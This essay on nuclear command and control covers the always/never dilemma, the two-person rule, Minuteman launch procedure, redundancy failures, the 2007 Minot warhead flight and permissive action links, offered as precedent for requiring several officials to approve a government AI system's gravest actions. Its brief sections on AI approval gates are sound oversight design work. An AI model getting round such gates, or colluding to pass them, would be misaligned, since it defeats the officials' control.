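# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and control as a precedent for requiring several approvers for government AI actions

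## The demand that nuclear weapons always work and never be misused

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and, if its leaders so decide, uses them. Its designers have to ensure that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even in the minutes after a surprise attack, and never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an officer acting alone. A safeguard that serves one of these demands tends to weaken the other. The American political scientist Peter Feaver gave this conflict its usual name, the always/never dilemma, and set it out in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Governments have faced the dilemma since the early Cold War, and their experience is relevant to the control of powerful AI systems in government, because some people propose that such a system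 should carry out its gravest orders only after several officials have approved them.

Both demands come from a wish to avoid nuclear war, which is part of what makes the conflict between them hard to resolve. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, explained "always" through deterrence. An adversary that believed a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. He based "never" on the risk that a single detonation might start an escalation that threatens civilization. Putting safety before readiness therefore does not settle the matter, since on this account a failure of readiness is itself a danger. A reader who doubts that deterrence needs near-certain retaliation will weigh the two demands differently.

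Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear force, took up Feaver's phrase in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. In a passage that the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that political leaders wanted the military to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at any time, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States. They also wanted no serious weapon accident, accidental detonation or unauthorized use, ever. Sagan writes that the commands "have been asked to do the impossible." He thinks they did worse than Americans knew at the time but better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and he attributes the failures he found to the inherent limits of organizations, not to incompetence.

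### Positive and negative control

Specialists divide the dilemma into positive control, the assurance that crews will carry out a valid order, and negative control, the assurance that nothing will happen without one. Hardened radio links and spare command posts add positive control. Measures that add negative control include the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into the weapon, and rules that nobody may handle a weapon alone.

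The difference between negative and positive control is clearest when a force loses contact with the capital. Narang's (2019) essay on regional nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes two ways a force can behave at that moment. A force that leans toward negative control fails safe, meaning its weapons cannot be used without word from the centre, while one that leans toward positive control fails deadly, meaning whoever holds the weapons can still fire them. Feaver describes an inert force as having failed impotent if an enemy strike has cut the line and the country now needs its weapons. Whether weapons that stay locked are a sign of a safeguard working or a deterrent failing therefore depends on why the code did not arrive.

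A perfect system would let the highest political authority enable the weapons only at the moment of decision. This would require communications that could survive anything, which no state can be sure of having.

### What each measure costs

Bombers are the clearest example. In the early Cold War, the United States kept some of them in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, out of reach of a surprise strike on their airfields. But this gave crews the physical ability to deliver a bomb, and it meant that aircraft flew long hours with live weapons. According to the fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, crews dropped bombs by mistake, planes crashed, and several of these accidents nearly caused a nuclear explosion, but enough of the safety systems worked to prevent one. The United States ended airborne alert in 1968, the day after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule,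 Greenland, and contaminated the surrounding area.

Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, also had a cheaper compromise. Crews on the ground took off at an alarm and flew toward a "Fail Safe" point, beyond which they needed a further order to continue. *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a Time article from the late 1950s, reported that crews set out without knowing whether the flight was a test or real, and that no aircraft had ever flown past the point. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the procedure foolproof. No one could know that, but the idea was good because the bombers escaped destruction on the runway and their commanders had hours to change their minds.

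Missiles take those hours away, because they can't be recalled after launch. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former Pentagon official, discusses launch under attack, which means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. The argument for it rested entirely on the "always" requirement. Once the enemy's warheads landed, no one could guarantee that the command network would still work, and even if it did, the retaliation would be weaker. Davis says that launch under attack became the operational default in the Cold War despite what policymakers intended.

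The danger this created on the "never" side became clear on 9 November 1979. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone at three in the morning that the North American air defence command was reporting a large Soviet attack. A second call confirmed the report, and a third told him the alarm was false. Officials blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. Davis, relying on details released in 2012, attributes the alarm to a software fault that apparently nobody could reproduce. He now recommends planning on the assumption that a response to a surprise attack could wait many hours, and he notes that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s projected that the United States would retaliate massively even after a Soviet first strike. If that assessment was right, the country risked a mistaken launch for a fairly small gain in the certainty of retaliation.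 Davis calls his paper a think piece, though, and allows that a full study might change his mind.

Dispersing nuclear weapons makes them harder to destroy but easier to misuse than keeping them in a locked depot, with warheads apart from missiles. Narang's example is Pakistan, which appears to keep its weapons disassembled under tight central control in peacetime. He expects that if the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and prepare to move them toward the front, where their crews might face few if any physical barriers to firing. Much of this is inference, since states guard the details closely. But whatever the details, a crew that can fire after losing contact with its commanders can also fire without their permission.

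Some safeguards sacrifice less reliability than others. American warheads carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical sequence of an intended delivery, such as the right spin and change of altitude. These sensors keep an accidentally dropped bomb inert without stopping a properly delivered one from going off. Feaver favours spending on measures that give a president more time, such as better communications and missile defences, because extra time can reduce the risk of a mistake without disabling any weapons. He is warier of tight restrictions. The more tightly senior commanders restrain their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to devise work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. Students of the subject call this the paradox of control, in which a restriction that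 looks strong on paper can weaken protection against misuse.

### Civilian control as a third demand

Preventing unauthorized use does not settle who may authorize it. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, therefore describe a trilemma. Its third part is civilian control, the requirement that elected leaders and their civilian deputies make the decision and control it far more tightly than decisions about conventional arms. A general who fires a nuclear weapon under standing instructions from the president has broken no rule against unauthorized use, even though no civilian made the decision at the time.

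President Eisenhower had to plan for a Soviet strike that killed him or cut him off before he could give an order. His administration used pre-delegation, or permission given in advance. Instructions based on an authorization of May 1957 allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when time "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. From Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held some pre-delegated authority. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of it in 1976, and it is not publicly known whether any remains.

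Feaver and Geers acknowledge the advantages of pre-delegation. It costs almost nothing compared with hardening communications against every possible attack. It keeps the legal chain intact, since the commander acts on the president's prior order, and the president can take the authority back once communications are restored. Their objection is that the commander must hold everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order, because a lock whose code sits in the capital would defeat the purpose if all contact with the capital were lost. He can then make an illegitimate order look genuine to everyone below him. Pre-delegation helps meet the "always" demand but weakens both of the others, and it stays safe only as long as each of those commanders is honest and follows his instructions.

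Pre-delegation, which authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, depended heavily on their temperament. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Eisenhower accepted pre-delegation reluctantly. In a 1958 meeting on nuclear air defence weapons, he cited the military theorist Clausewitz's point that war is a political act, so one must expect civil authorities to seek control of it. Feaver and Geers say in one place that pre-delegation appears to reinforce civilian control and in another that it sacrifices it. Both can be true, because the president can keep legal authority on paper while a general makes the actual choice.

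### Who can fire, and when

Feaver distinguishes between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, leaders keep authority over the weapons at the centre, usually with locks or physical separation. Under delegative control, they pass it down to commanders in the field. Assertive control favours "never" but risks paralysis if the centre is destroyed. Delegative control reduces that risk but makes misuse more likely.

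Later writers found the pair too static. Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually delegates, because someone in the field must be able to fire the weapon, and that the useful question is when. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, also sorts states by when they delegate the ability to use the weapons. Delegative states do so in peacetime, conditional states early in a crisis, and assertive states late in a crisis. He counts Russia and North Korea as conditional and China as assertive. The conditional arrangement worries him because control loosens just as fear and confusion rise, and because an adversary may mistake the preparations for a sign of attack. By Narang's account, the United States delegated heavily in peacetime during the Cold War. The crews of its missile submarines could launch even after losing contact with national leaders.

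*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the ability to launch nuclear weapons from the authority to order their launch, which most nuclear states place much higher in the chain of command. In the United States the president has sole authority, meaning that no one else has to consent. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase that Americans call the "football". The president would normally confer with advisers, then prove his or her identity to a military command centre by code. Officers there turn the decision into a short coded message and send it to submarines, bombers and underground missile posts, where crews check the codes, open their safes and launch. At this stage the two-person rule requires two qualified people to act together, so that neither can take a dangerous step alone. Lewis and Tertrais note that many other countries, unlike the United States,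 give the defence minister or the chief of the general staff an important part in the process.

The people at the bottom of the chain of command can check an order's form far better than its origin. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night on duty in a Montana launch bunker during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when an order came to raise the readiness of American nuclear forces. He and his colleagues assumed the decision was the president's, but Nixon was asleep, and a group of officials had ordered the worldwide alert without him. The order was for an alert, not a launch, but nobody in the bunker had any idea who had made the decision.

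Even so, the chain includes many people, and Feaver thinks their presence matters more than any device in it. Engineers could have removed them from the launch sequence decades ago, but he says every generation of strategic leaders has understood that this would be extremely foolish, because people catch errors as well as introduce them.

### Several approvers for an AI system

An AI system that carries out government orders could remove many of those people from other kinds of grave action, and requiring approvals is one way to bring some of them back. A quorum is the number of approvers in a named group who must agree before an order takes effect, such as two of three. An approval gate blocks the AI system's action until the quorum approves it. Without a gate, the quorum is only a rule that an operator in a hurry can skip.

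Suppose that each of three officials approves a proper order in time nine times in ten and an improper order one time in ten, and that their answers are independent. These numbers are invented to illustrate what a quorum can do.

| Approvals needed | Proper orders that go through | Improper orders that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One official, acting alone | 90% | 10% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
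| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials meets both demands better than relying on one, so adding approvers need not reduce reliability. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the deadline is so short that each official manages to answer and approve a proper order only 30% of the time, the two-of-three rule lets through 21.6% of proper orders, compared with 30% for a single official. The officials may also not err independently, since three people who look at the same false warning, or who owe their posts to the same leader, are likely to be wrong together.

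The question for AI is whether orders to powerful government systems should need several approvers, and what would be lost by requiring them when action is urgent. Feaver and Geers faced a similar question about cyber operations. They found the same pressures of speed, surprise and specialized skill as with nuclear weapons, but expected the always/never dilemma to apply less sharply, partly because attacks on networks are almost constant and the United States tolerates most of them. Government uses of AI range from the routine to the catastrophic, and the harm from a delayed approval will vary just as widely.

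## How the two-person rule works and what it protects against

The two-person rule is a quorum of two out of two. American forces apply it to launching nuclear missiles and to handling nuclear weapons in storage. The best-documented launch procedure is for the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile that the Air Force first deployed in the early 1960s and whose third version is still on alert.

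### From the order to the key turn

A Minuteman crew consists of two officers, a commander and a deputy, who work in an underground launch control centre. Each crew is responsible for ten missiles in separate silos. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at Delta One, a retired Minuteman II centre that the agency now runs as a historic site. An alarm would sound, and a coded launch order would come over the loudspeaker. The officers would check that the message was authentic and then open a small red safe above the deputy's console, which held two launch keys. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, both officers put their own padlocks on the safe at the start of each shift, so neither could take out the keys alone.

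The officers would strap themselves into their chairs and put their keys into the consoles. The commander would call out the codes one character at a time, and the deputy would check and repeat each one. Then both would turn their keys together. The switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. This would produce a single "launch vote". The missiles would leave their silos only if a second vote came from another control centre or an airborne command post.

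The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Launching Missiles*, puts the whole sequence at less than five minutes. Blair, the former launch officer who was on duty during the 1973 alert, recalled in interviews in the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair* that a crew could decode an order, fetch the keys and fire in 60 seconds. Either way, the crew has time to confirm that an order is genuine but almost none to consider whether it is wise.

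On the Minuteman III, a launch also requires a code that enables the missile. In *The myth of the big red button*, an officer whom Wiese interviewed for the Air Force compares this step to cocking a pistol. To launch, the two officers must then turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, and a second crew elsewhere must do the same. "One crew can't launch by themselves," the officer says. Blair has said that the Air Force kept the enabling code set to zeros for years, so during that period the code added little and the two-person rule provided most of the protection.

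The 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* shows that any crew in a squadron can vote on any of the squadron's missiles. Blair's crew controlled ten missiles and stood ready to take over forty more, which suggests that five launch centres share fifty missiles. A Minuteman launch therefore needs votes from two of the five crews, and both officers in a crew must agree to cast its vote. One crew cannot launch alone, but if a crew refuses a genuine order or is killed in an attack, two others can still supply the votes. Wiese adds that a centre can try to inhibit a launch and that several centres together can override it, so no single crew has a veto.

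### When only one centre survives

This arrangement is weak on the "always" side. If an attack destroyed four of the five centres, the surviving crew would have only one of the two votes it needed.

The Air Force uses airborne command posts as a backup to the missile control centres. During the Cold War it kept one of these aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air at all times, and the people aboard could launch the missiles if the enemy had knocked out the control centres. The aircraft could also add its vote to that of a single surviving crew. Crews still have to send the missiles a routine signal every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. If they miss it and do not respond within ten minutes, the missiles do not launch, but they begin to accept launch commands from an aircraft.

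The Air Force and the Park Service do not say in their public descriptions whether a sole surviving centre could launch without an aircraft, perhaps after a delay in which no other centre objected. Taken literally, Wiese's account means that the missiles would stay in their silos. The Air Force has good reason not to publish the answer, since it would be useful to an enemy planning a first strike.

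Wiese reasonably presents the aircraft as a protection even against a squadron whose crews have all turned traitor. But this also means that the people aboard can do what no single crew on the ground can, and Wiese does not say how many of them must agree. A backup that meets the "always" requirement must be able to bypass the ordinary quorum, so it needs a quorum of its own.

### Two people in storage

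When no launch is under way, the risk is that someone steals, damages or tampers with a weapon. The U.S. Air Force therefore designates "no-lone zones", areas that nobody may occupy alone. These include launch capsules and the shelters where bases keep their warheads. *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Raaberg's inquiry into a 2007 lapse of custody, describes the rules for a shelter. Everyone enters through a single point, and one person vouches for them and keeps count of who is inside. The Air Force's missile safety rules also require numbered seals on certain launch-centre equipment, which make tampering easier to notice. Russia uses a three-man rule for the forces that guard its nuclear weapons, according to Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

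The two-person rule demands more of the second person at launch than in custody. At launch, the second officer has to act, and the missile stays where it is if he does nothing, so inattention makes the weapon less reliable. In a storage shelter, the second person only has to be present. Work goes ahead even if he is daydreaming or does not understand what his colleague is doing, so inattention there makes the weapon less safe. Designers of a system in which officials approve an AI's actions face the same choice, because they can count an official's silence as either refusal or consent.

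### Which threats the rule stops

The two-person rule protects best against a single disloyal or unstable officer. It also protects against one person's mistakes. A deputy who hears the commander read out a wrong character can stop the sequence, and two people are less likely to make the same reading error than one person is to make it alone.

The two-person rule does much less against two people who agree. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* uses the case to warn organizations against assuming that their own people are loyal. Launch officers have also colluded, though over far smaller things. Air Force rules let one officer nap in the capsule while the other stays awake, provided that the eight-ton blast door is shut. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*,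 in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in the spring of 2013 crews at two bases left the door open during a nap. The Air Force punished both members of each crew. Nobody came near a launch, but each pair had agreed to break a rule meant to protect them. By then the Air Force no longer relied on the pair alone, because in the 1970s it had removed the enabling code from the capsules so that a crew would receive it only with a launch order.

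The two-person rule also doesn't catch errors that both people share. *The Many Dimensions of Human Fallibility* (Dumas, 2023) lists boredom, habit, isolation and long periods of high stress among the causes of failure in dangerous systems, and in a launch capsule these affect both officers at once. The officers also have the same training and read the same message.

The two-person rule offers little protection against an order that is genuine but wrong. As the 1973 alert showed, two officers can check a message's codes but not who made the decision or why. They can also do little about an unlawful order from the top of the chain of command.

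The Air Force tries to reduce these risks before a shift begins by screening people. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors watch everyone with access to nuclear weapons for mental, physical and personal problems. Wiese notes that the program serves both demands, because it removes people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn the key when ordered to. Screening lowers the chance that any one person fails, but it does not make two people's failures independent, and the two-person rule depends heavily on that independence.

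### What independence is worth

In an invented example, each officer has a 0.001 chance of acting without authority and a 0.01 chance of failing to act on a proper order, and the officers' failures are independent.

The two-person rule shows the always/never dilemma in its simplest form, because requiring two officers to act makes misuse less likely but makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose each officer independently has a 0.001 chance of being willing to take part in misuse and a 0.01 chance of failing to carry out a proper order. The chance that both would take part in misuse is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that at least one fails to carry out a proper order is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, twice the rate for one officer working alone.

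Requiring any two of three people to approve avoids most of this trade-off. Three different pairs could misuse the weapon, so the probability of misuse is roughly 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. A proper order fails only if at least two of the three people fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Compared with requiring both of two people, the risk of misuse triples but remains tiny, while the chance of failing to act drops by a factor of more than sixty.

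If the officers' decisions are not independent, and a rogue officer can win over any given colleague one time in ten, the chance that a particular member of the pair starts a plot and succeeds is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. Either member could start it, so the total chance of misuse is about two in ten thousand, two hundred times the chance in the independent case.

| Officers needed | Misuse per million, independent | Misuse per million, rogue persuades one colleague in ten | Failure to act on a proper order |
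|---|---|---|---|
| One, acting alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two of two | 1 | about 200 | about 2% |
| Two of three | 3 | about 570 | about 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule loses the most protection. Any of the three people can start a plot and then try to recruit either of the other two, so the rule is a little less than twice as safe against misuse as a single officer. The example understates the protection in one respect, because it assumes a plotter can approach colleagues without consequence. In practice, a colleague who refuses can report the plotter, who has to weigh that risk before asking anyone. Whether people who refuse also report the attempt therefore deserves as much attention as the size of the quorum.

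Shared causes also make the figures for failure to act unreliable. If a fifth of each officer's failures come from something that affects all three at once, such as a message that never arrives, a two-of-three rule fails to act about 0.2% of the time. That is seven times the figure in the table, and adding more officers would barely help.

The same calculation for the whole Minuteman squadron, where two independent crews out of five are needed, gives a chance of misuse of about one in a hundred billion and a chance of failure of less than one in a million. Neither number is believable, because practically all the remaining risk at that level lies in whatever the crews have in common, which the calculation leaves out. Separate capsules help, because a rogue officer can't threaten or plead with a crew he can't see, but all five crews get their orders from the same source.

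### Sagan on redundancy

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a site less secure.

An extra component can introduce a fault that brings down the whole system, which engineers call a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Similarly, an extra guard may work for the attackers, and the third officer in the table is one more person who might go rogue.

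People also do less when they know that others share the task. Sagan calls this social shirking, and psychologists call it the bystander effect. NASA's Genesis spacecraft may be an example. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the cause, which is a reasonable guess.

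Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, the tendency of people who feel safer to take more risks. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will get around a safeguard that slows them down, for example by propping open a locked door. This is much the same as Feaver's work-arounds.

The Thule crash of 1968, which ended airborne alert, shows how one accident could disable both a system and its backup. Geoff Forden retells the story from Sagan's earlier book in Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009). Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling over the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the station fell silent, the crew could check whether an enemy had destroyed it. That bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, both would have gone silent, and commanders might have mistaken this for an attack.

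Bunn, who replied to Sagan's 2004 argument in the same journal, thinks it shows that guards are not like spare parts, but not that a site should have fewer of them. Much depends on how each added guard is assumed to affect the others. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force is then most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92%, with five guards, and never falls to zero. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100%.

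No public data showed which of these curves was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Those data would probably understate shirking, because guards know when a test is under way. He also pointed out that a larger force can help against insiders. A small force may not have enough people to keep two at every critical post, and one traitor among twenty guards does less harm than one among five.

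Other responses to Sagan's article do little to change this conclusion. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that the pitfalls of redundancy had received too much emphasis. Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation in which common-mode errors made extra guards backfire and shirking made this worse, while overcompensation alone did no damage. Because he built it from Sagan's own hypotheses, it tests whether the argument is consistent but provides little evidence about how guards behave. Sagan's article gives no reason to prefer one approver to two, but it does give a strong reason to distrust any calculation that assumes each added approver is independent and attentive.

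### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale air base in Louisiana. Its crew did not know that it was carrying six nuclear warheads under one wing.

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after replacing their warheads with inert payloads. Each flight carried a pylon, or rack of six missiles, under each wing. A live missile looks the same from outside as an inert one, so people had to check what was in it. According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, staff at Minot had decided to swap one of the scheduled pylons for another whose parts were closer to expiry. They recorded the swap in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used day to day. The crews therefore fetched the original pylon,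 whose missiles still had their warheads.

Four groups were supposed to verify the payload before take-off: the crew that opened the shelter, the crew that towed the pylons, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. None did it properly. Raaberg, who interviewed more than seventy witnesses, found that the aircrew's radar navigator had checked only one missile, on the pylon that was actually inert. After the plane landed, the warheads sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a towing crew there followed the procedure and found them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) reports that 36 hours had passed by then.

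Raaberg concluded that the aircrew could not have armed or launched the missiles. The crew could have dropped them in an emergency, though, and Sagan points out in *On the Brink* (The American Scholar) that the pilots would not have followed the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons because they did not know they were carrying any.

Independent mistakes can't explain why all four groups missed a live warhead, so something must have made them fail together. Even if each group missed one as often as one time in ten, four independent misses would happen only once in ten thousand such loads. The Air Force planned fewer than twenty flights, one every other week over an expected eight months.

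The checks failed partly because everyone started from the same wrong schedule and believed that the load was inert. Raaberg traced the schedule to informal slides, prepared by a very junior airman, which everyone used in place of the signed weekly plan. The staff "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received." The Defense Science Board found that the checks had also become lax over the years. Verifying a shelter's contents should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work starts, but crews had started hooking up the trailer during the check. A sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones around the inert pylons. Some crew members did not think that "verify" meant physically looking. Inspectors noticed none of this, partly because their exercises sometimes involved only one aircraft.

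Sagan regards the incident as a case of his redundancy problem, in which everyone assumed that someone else would check. Raaberg directly supports this for the schedulers, writing that they all assumed the others were doing their jobs. For the crews who handled the missiles, the board's evidence points at least as much to a shared false belief and to confusion about the rules. Raaberg blamed training, discipline, supervision and leadership, and the Air Force relieved three commanders, as reported in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. These explanations are compatible, and the investigations did not try to separate them. In any case, a second person on each team would have made little difference. The tow team had two members, but someone who also thought the load was harmless would have had no reason to object.

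The incident also offers some support for Bunn, because a later check worked after earlier ones had failed. The board did not recommend removing any checks, and it wanted to bring back an older practice in which every group that took over a weapon confirmed its serial number and signed a formal document. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for missile warheads. Signing for a specific serial number makes it harder for people to assume that someone else has checked the weapon. The board also recommended storing live and inert missiles in separate buildings, which would prevent mix-ups instead of relying on people to catch them.

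In another review three and a half years after the flight, the board found progress but also some serious remaining problems. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that its recommendations included inspecting the bomber and missile units less often.

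## How permissive action links lock a weapon

The two-person rule depends on both people answering to the government that owns the weapon. By 1960, this was no longer true of some American nuclear weapons in Europe. Under NATO's sharing arrangements, the United States kept custody of bombs and warheads that allied aircraft and missiles would deliver in a war, and some of those aircraft stood on alert with the bombs loaded. The United States developed the permissive action link (PAL) as part of its effort to keep control of these weapons.

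### One sentry on a German airfield

In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retells what Agnew remembered years later. At one airbase he saw nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers and asked the young American guarding them what he would do if the pilots took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

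Steven Bellovin, a computer security specialist, has studied the locks for decades from open sources. His *Permissive Action Links* (1999) quotes a version by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver in which the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. In either version, American control depended on one soldier with a rifle. Stein and Feaver add that the visitors thought the arrangement might be illegal. Congress also worried that officers in an allied country might override their own government. This fear later gained some support when France set off a nuclear device in Algeria during a revolt by its generals so that they could not seize it.

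The idea for the lock came from work on preventing accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), an internal history by an engineer at the laboratory, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, traces the idea to a routine briefing that Agnew received in 1960. The flight sensors that keep a dropped warhead inert could not protect a nuclear demolition charge, which soldiers carry into place, so Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch inside the weapon that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. After the European tour, Agnew saw that such a switch could also determine who controlled a bomb, because nobody could arm it without knowing the pulses.

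Not everyone agreed that a lock was needed. Three high-level committees studied custody in 1961, and according to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no hardware, on the view that guarding the weapons was enough. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a historical commentary reprinted by OpEdNews, describes committee members who thought that weapons at the front were vulnerable to a "sudden onslaught" and recommended pulling them back.

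### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly locks could be installed on the weapons in Europe and how much they would cost. Wiesner replied on 29 May 1962 with five possible programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Two others covered only weapons assigned to allied forces, one including those in Britain and one excluding them. The largest covered every weapon sent to NATO commands, American and allied, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads, could finish the smallest by June 1963 and the largest by August 1964.

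On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the largest option. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160, records the decision, with Wiesner's paper attached. Kennedy also told the Commission to start urgent research on more advanced locks. Stevens puts the programme's extra funding at $23 million.

Under the plan, bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. The plugs for short-range missiles and an artillery shell would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner proposed nothing specific for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be placed close to the enemy.

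### Whom the locks were meant to stop

Bellovin argues that people misunderstand the purpose of PALs. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), he wrote that the threat was physical capture and that it "had nothing to do with our own launch officers." *When your security is too secure* (2025) repeats the argument and traces Kennedy's order to two concerns, the countries that hosted American weapons and the risk that Soviet-bloc forces would overrun the bases. If the locks were meant only for foreigners and thieves, PALs are a weak precedent for checks on a government's own officials.

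Wiesner's paper gives Bellovin only partial support. It lists four things that a lock might do, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

- protect a weapon from "an individual psychotic"
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces" in a crisis or in combat
- make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it

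Two of these plainly include American soldiers. Wiesner thought existing precautions already met the first aim at least in part. He thought the new equipment would add "probably decisive" protection against individual psychotics and would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops under pressure. He was least confident about capture, the threat Bellovin puts first. He wrote that the United States could not fully rule out the use of a seized weapon until engineers had developed a way for it to destroy itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

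This is good evidence of what Wiesner thought the locks could do, but weaker evidence of why Kennedy wanted them. Wiesner said he had not designed the programme around any one aim, and his review left out the legal and political questions that had bothered Congress. According to OpEdNews, General Earle Partridge, who led one of the 1961 studies, found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but asked for better protection against the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. So Bellovin is probably right about where the pressure for the locks came from.

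His claim about launch officers also holds if read narrowly, because Kennedy's order covered weapons sent to NATO commands and not the Minuteman crews in Montana and North Dakota. But Wiesner's paper and Bellovin's own writings contradict the broader idea that nobody had American troops in mind. In the 2004 post he says that a junior officer about to be overrun might have fired a nuclear weapon "out of desperation", and that PALs solved that problem too. His lecture slides from the same year, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, list rogue or pressured American troops among the threats, although he marks the allies as the original reason. He also quotes Wiesner's line about individual psychotics there, but only to ask whether it might have led American codebreakers to invent digital signatures.

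The government was soon considering locks for its missiles at home as well. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* includes an August 1963 paper titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman". Bellovin accepts that the coded locks the Air Force later put on those missiles were meant to restrain the launch crews. The distance between the two launch keys was a weaker safeguard than it seemed. Bellovin has read that launch officers had all worked out how one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string.

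### What the public knows about the design

In outline, a permissive action link (PAL) keeps a break in the circuits that arm a weapon until someone enters the right code. The details are secret, and Bellovin, who never held a clearance, says the open literature does not allow a definite account of how PALs work. The earliest combination locks had three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half the number, which built the two-person rule into the lock. The most recent type Bellovin describes takes twelve digits. Some types accept several codes, such as one that arms a particular group of weapons and another for training that gives a realistic response without unlocking anything.

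A short code can be guessed. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, and a thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. Later PALs therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. With an illustrative limit of five tries, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 2,000 against a four-digit code and five in a trillion against a twelve-digit one. The limit also makes it harder to meet the "always" requirement, because a frightened crew can use up the tries too, and Stein and Feaver write that a weapon disabled in this way has to go back to the factory.

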